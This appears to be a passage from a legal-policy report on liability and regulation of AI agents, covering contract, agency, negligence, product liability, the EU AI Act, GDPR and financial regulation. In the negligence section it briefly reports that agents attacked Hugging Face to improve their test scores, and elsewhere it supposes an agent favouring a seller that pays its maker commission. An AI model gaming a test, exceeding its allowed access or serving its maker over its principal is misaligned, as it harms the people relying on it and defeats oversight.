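Reed and colleagues point to a rule that fits the disputed offer. Under a model law from the UN Commission on International Trade Law, a company is responsible for contracts its automated system makes, unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The model law has force only in countries that adopt it.

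The rule is fair when one side is a person, because the wholesaler cannot see the manager's private instructions to her agent, but it is harder to apply when both sides use agents. A human salesperson would probably have asked why a customer who wanted gluten-free flour was accepting wheat. A court would have to decide whether to expect the same of an AI sales agent, and whether the wholesaler "ought to have known" something that only its software had processed.

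Agency law offers another comparison. It governs people who act for others, such as an employee who orders flour for a bakery. The employee's orders bind the employer if they are within the employee's authority, and the employee owes the employer loyalty. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe duties or pay damages, but the same problems arise when a company relies on it. Noam Kolt, a co-author of *Regulating AI Agents*, identifies three of them in an earlier article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025):

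- *Information asymmetry.* The purchasing agent may have compared five products and told the manager about only one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that it is difficult to determine what an agent knows or ought to know, and therefore what it should have disclosed.
- *Discretionary authority.* An instruction to buy gluten-free flour does not settle whether the agent may accept a substitute.
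- *Loyalty.* The agent might favour a wholesaler that pays commission to the agent's maker.

Kolt argues that conventional solutions to these problems have limits when the agent is software. A bakery can give a human buyer a bonus for good purchases or dismiss one who takes bribes, but it cannot discipline a program in the same way, so it has to rely more on technical restrictions and checking the results.

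One proposal is to amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. This could clarify when a program's orders bind a company, but would not by itself compensate anyone, because the program has no money. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* also objects that this debate relies heavily on the common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and neglects other legal systems. Agents can easily trade across borders, so a solution limited to common-law countries would leave many of their contracts uncertain.

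### Negligence and foreseeability

If the bakery has to bear the loss, it might sue the company that built its purchasing agent. To succeed in negligence, it would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk, and so caused the loss. English law restricts such claims when the loss is purely financial, so the bakery's contract with the company would probably matter more. Negligence becomes more important if the bakery sells the bread as gluten-free and a customer with coeliac disease falls ill.

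Foreseeability is hard to judge because agents can fail in strange ways. In Anthropic's first vending-machine experiment, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent sold metal cubes below cost. Anyone might have predicted bad pricing, but few would have predicted that the agent would offer to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. They also cite Fraser and Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control. In the flour case, the developer may know that the model confuses product names without knowing that a bakery depends on it. The bakery knows that the wrong flour could make customers ill but not that the model is prone to this mistake.

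This difficulty is real but easy to exaggerate, because common-law courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A purchasing agent that buys the wrong product is an obvious risk, and the bakery can guard against it by reading the label on the sack. Foreseeability is harder to establish when the kind of harm is new, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. Each public incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

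Courts then need a standard for judging the agent's performance. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should do at least as well as a person in the same situation. The UK has adopted a similar test for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts can apply this standard with help from people who know the job.

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together, however. Suppose 1,000 bakeries each place 100 orders a year, and human buyers get 1% of them wrong. Those 1,000 wrong orders are spread across many people and days. If all the bakeries use the same agent, a single catalogue fault could cause 1,000 wrong orders in one morning. The agent would match the human error rate for the year, but the wholesalers and insurers would have to deal with all the losses at once. *Solicitors Journal* warns of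 this kind of correlated loss.

Liability can also discourage monitoring. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can plead ignorance if it barely watches its agents, because close monitoring creates evidence of what it knew. Courts and legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to show that they took care. *Solicitors Journal* suggests that courts may ask what authority the company delegated, whether a person could really have intervened, and whether anyone can independently reconstruct the agent's actions. They may also ask which actions the company had made technically impossible. An ordering system that blocks unapproved products would then be better evidence of care than an instruction telling the agent not to buy them.

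### Product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software.

The bakery could not recover its €1,000 under the directive, which covers injuries and damage to private property but not a business's financial losses. The customer who became ill could use it to claim against the bakery, because the bread itself was defective. A claim against the maker of the purchasing agent would be harder, because she would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused her illness even though the bakery could have read the label.

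### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

Liability law mostly deals with losses after they occur, while the EU AI Act imposes duties in advance. The Act places most of these duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model broad enough, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). That definition covers systems whose outputs, including decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". An order for flour seems to qualify, because the model must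 generate the order before the software can send it. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that the Act covers most agents.

The Act already bans harmful manipulation, and its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, if the bakery's agent phones a human salesperson, the salesperson should generally learn that the caller is an AI system.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their intended purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Software that buys flour for a bakery is not on the Act's list, even though the wrong flour can make someone seriously ill.

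The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for companies to avoid the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that adding a human approver would not take a system out of the class, because it does not change what the system is for. Dividing the work among several agents would not do so either. If one agent reads applications, another scores them and another drafts the shortlist, they count as one system when their combined output materially influences the decision. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed this as a way to prevent "artificial segmentation". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

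For a recruitment agent, the high-risk duties would include the following.

| Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|
| **Human oversight** | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer assigns competent, trained staff |
| **Logging** | The system records events, and the deployer keeps the logs |
| **Monitoring after release** | The provider collects evidence of how the system performs, and the deployer suspends it if there is reason to think it poses a risk |
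| **Serious incidents** | The provider reports them to the authorities |
| **Substantial modification** | The system needs a new conformity assessment |

Reed and colleagues describe most of the deployer's duties as duties of care, but the duty to suspend a risky system is absolute. An employer that cannot stop its recruitment agent without losing hundreds of half-processed applications will find this duty hard to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the oversight rules are poorly suited to systems that companies buy for their ability to work largely alone.

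These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. They were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates.

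### Changes after the assessment

Ferrario explains that a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. So if a provider described in advance how a recruitment agent would learn from recruiters' corrections, learning within that description would not require a new assessment, but an unplanned change of model might.

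Unplanned gradual drift could also qualify if someone detects it. The test in the EU's Machinery Regulation is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A similar test would suit an agent that gains access to a bank account but keeps the same purpose.

According to the draft guidelines, a transitional rule exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date from these duties, unless their design later changes significantly. An older agent that changes only through its accumulated memory might never lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

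### A general-purpose agent as a test case

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can operate any program on a computer. One customer uses it to buy flour and another to rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the agent's classification depends on how the company presents the agent.

| How the seller presents the agent | Who probably has the provider's duties if a customer uses it to rank applicants |
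|---|---|
| As suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | The seller |
| Its terms forbid hiring decisions, but its advertising shows the agent ranking applicants | The seller |
| All its materials clearly and consistently limit the agent to purchasing | The customer, if it has changed the agent's intended purpose |

A seller that markets the agent for every use has to meet the high-risk duties, even if its customers only use it to buy flour. The seller can avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses, but an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if its other materials encourage those uses.

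*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety test for agents, takes the stricter view that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the agent's provider should have the high-risk duties. This is convincing if the provider advertised the agent for any task, but less so if it clearly ruled out recruitment. *Boiling the Frog* also suggests that the rule on linked systems could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk class. That seems too broad, because the rule concerns linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose.

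The hardest case is a customer that uses a system for a purpose the provider has clearly excluded. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. With older software, this might have meant rewriting code, but an employee could simply tell an agent to "rank these 40 applicants". If that instruction counts as a change of purpose, the employer could need technical documentation for a system it did not build. If not, nobody may have the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could settle this point.

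The Act's definitions therefore fit a general-purpose agent better than its division of responsibility does. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it is released, that its risks remain fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role.

The Act partly compensates through its rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of each customer's purpose. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk". If it does, the developer has to assess and manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. These rules apply to the largest developers, but not to a small company that builds a purchasing agent on someone else's model.

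### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents that handle personal data. Whoever decides why and how to process the data, the *controller*, is responsible for complying and must be able to demonstrate it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about how to process data, so the controller cannot blame the agent's autonomy.

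The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this, as Reed and colleagues recount. Although the system was not a modern AI agent, a company that blames its agent would be making much the same argument.

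Regulators enforcing the GDPR often treat a company more leniently if it followed their guidance and had good procedures. Reed and colleagues therefore compare the standard in practice to due diligence, which is less absolute than the standard the GDPR appears to set. Guidance on agents is still at an early stage. On 20 July 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published a joint note on agents with the French AI and Digital Council. The note identifies where agents may be hard to reconcile with the GDPR and suggests ways to reduce the risks, but Inside Global Tech stresses that the note does not set regulatory expectations.

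A single agent can fall under several laws at once. Reed and colleagues give the example of an EU bank that uses AI for credit scoring. The bank has to follow the GDPR, the AI Act, financial regulation, consumer credit rules and equality law. If the bank's monitoring reveals bias, that evidence could show that it has broken several of these rules.

### Financial regulators, security agencies and US standards

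In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is working on voluntary standards for agents. CAISI sits alongside NIST, which develops standards but does not regulate. In February 2026, CAISI launched its agent standards initiative, asked companies about security problems, and announced meetings on obstacles to adoption in healthcare, education and finance. Digital Watch quotes its acting director, Austin Mayron, as saying that CAISI wants to learn from industry what would help companies adopt agents. This approach may produce practical standards, but people harmed by agents may have less influence on them.

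In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use. Joshi and colleagues report that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Under the guidance, each bank must still govern the excluded systems. A bank that uses an agent to approve loans must therefore control it, but has less official advice on how to do so.

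British financial regulation places responsibility on firms and, for some duties, on individual senior managers. The FCA's 2026 Mills Review did not settle whether AI autonomy could excuse a firm, leaving that question to a future reform of liability. The UK Treasury can bring suppliers under supervision if a failure in their services could threaten financial stability. This power could eventually cover the largest AI developers, but it is meant to prevent widespread disruption, not to compensate a customer whose agent made a bad payment.

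Agents do not always repeat their decisions, so investigators under any of these regimes cannot rely on rerunning one to find out what happened. Joshi and colleagues note that the six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes alliance that published joint guidance on agents therefore call for a durable record of what the agent did and under whose authority.

Few of the measures aimed specifically at agents are binding.

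| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR | Binding now on those who process personal data with agents |
| FCA rules | Binding now on UK financial firms |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding, but show how the Commission reads the Act |
| CNIL's note | Exploratory |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that leaves agents out |
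| CAISI's initiative | Voluntary |
| Five Eyes advisory | Advice |
| Singapore's framework for agents and its SAFR specification for finance | Voluntary |

### Voluntary guidance, new rules or existing law

Supporters of voluntary guidance point out that agents change faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies widely used agents built on language models. Guidance such as Singapore's is quicker to revise. At the February 2026 panel that Digital Watch covered, the speakers agreed that voluntary standards were better than rules imposed from above. Their agreement is weak evidence, because a technology trade association organised the panel and many of the speakers worked for companies such as Google, Mastercard and Salesforce.

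Voluntary guidance can also matter in court. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World”*, which summarises a workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, lists the use of industry standards to judge negligence as an unsettled question. If a court treated Singapore's framework as evidence of reasonable care, a company that had ignored it might find it harder to defend itself.

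Those who prefer to rely on existing law can reply that it already covers much of what is needed. The law firm Steptoe says agents in the EU are subject to overlapping laws rather than a special regime. Contract law can resolve most versions of the flour dispute, and the Dutch case shows that a regulator can reject the excuse that a machine made the decision. Courts can also adapt existing law to agents that legislators have not foreseen. But a lawsuit requires someone who knows about the harm, can prove its cause and can afford to sue, and few bakeries would go to court over €1,000.

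New binding rules are most useful where the parties cannot solve the problem by contract. Reed and colleagues think existing forms of regulation can still work, but that regulators will have to require much more information sharing and oversee AI suppliers too. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded their research, so this conclusion is unlikely to reflect bias towards the funder. A duty to disclose known failures would help small deployers that have no power to negotiate. It would also be less likely to become outdated than detailed rules about how to build an agent.

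The Partnership on AI argues for gathering evidence before adopting prescriptive rules. This argument is strongest for such technical details and weaker for basic duties to keep records, disclose known faults and tell people when an agent has helped decide something important about them. For example, a wrongly rejected job applicant is unlikely to use her right to sue if nobody is required to tell her that an agent was involved.
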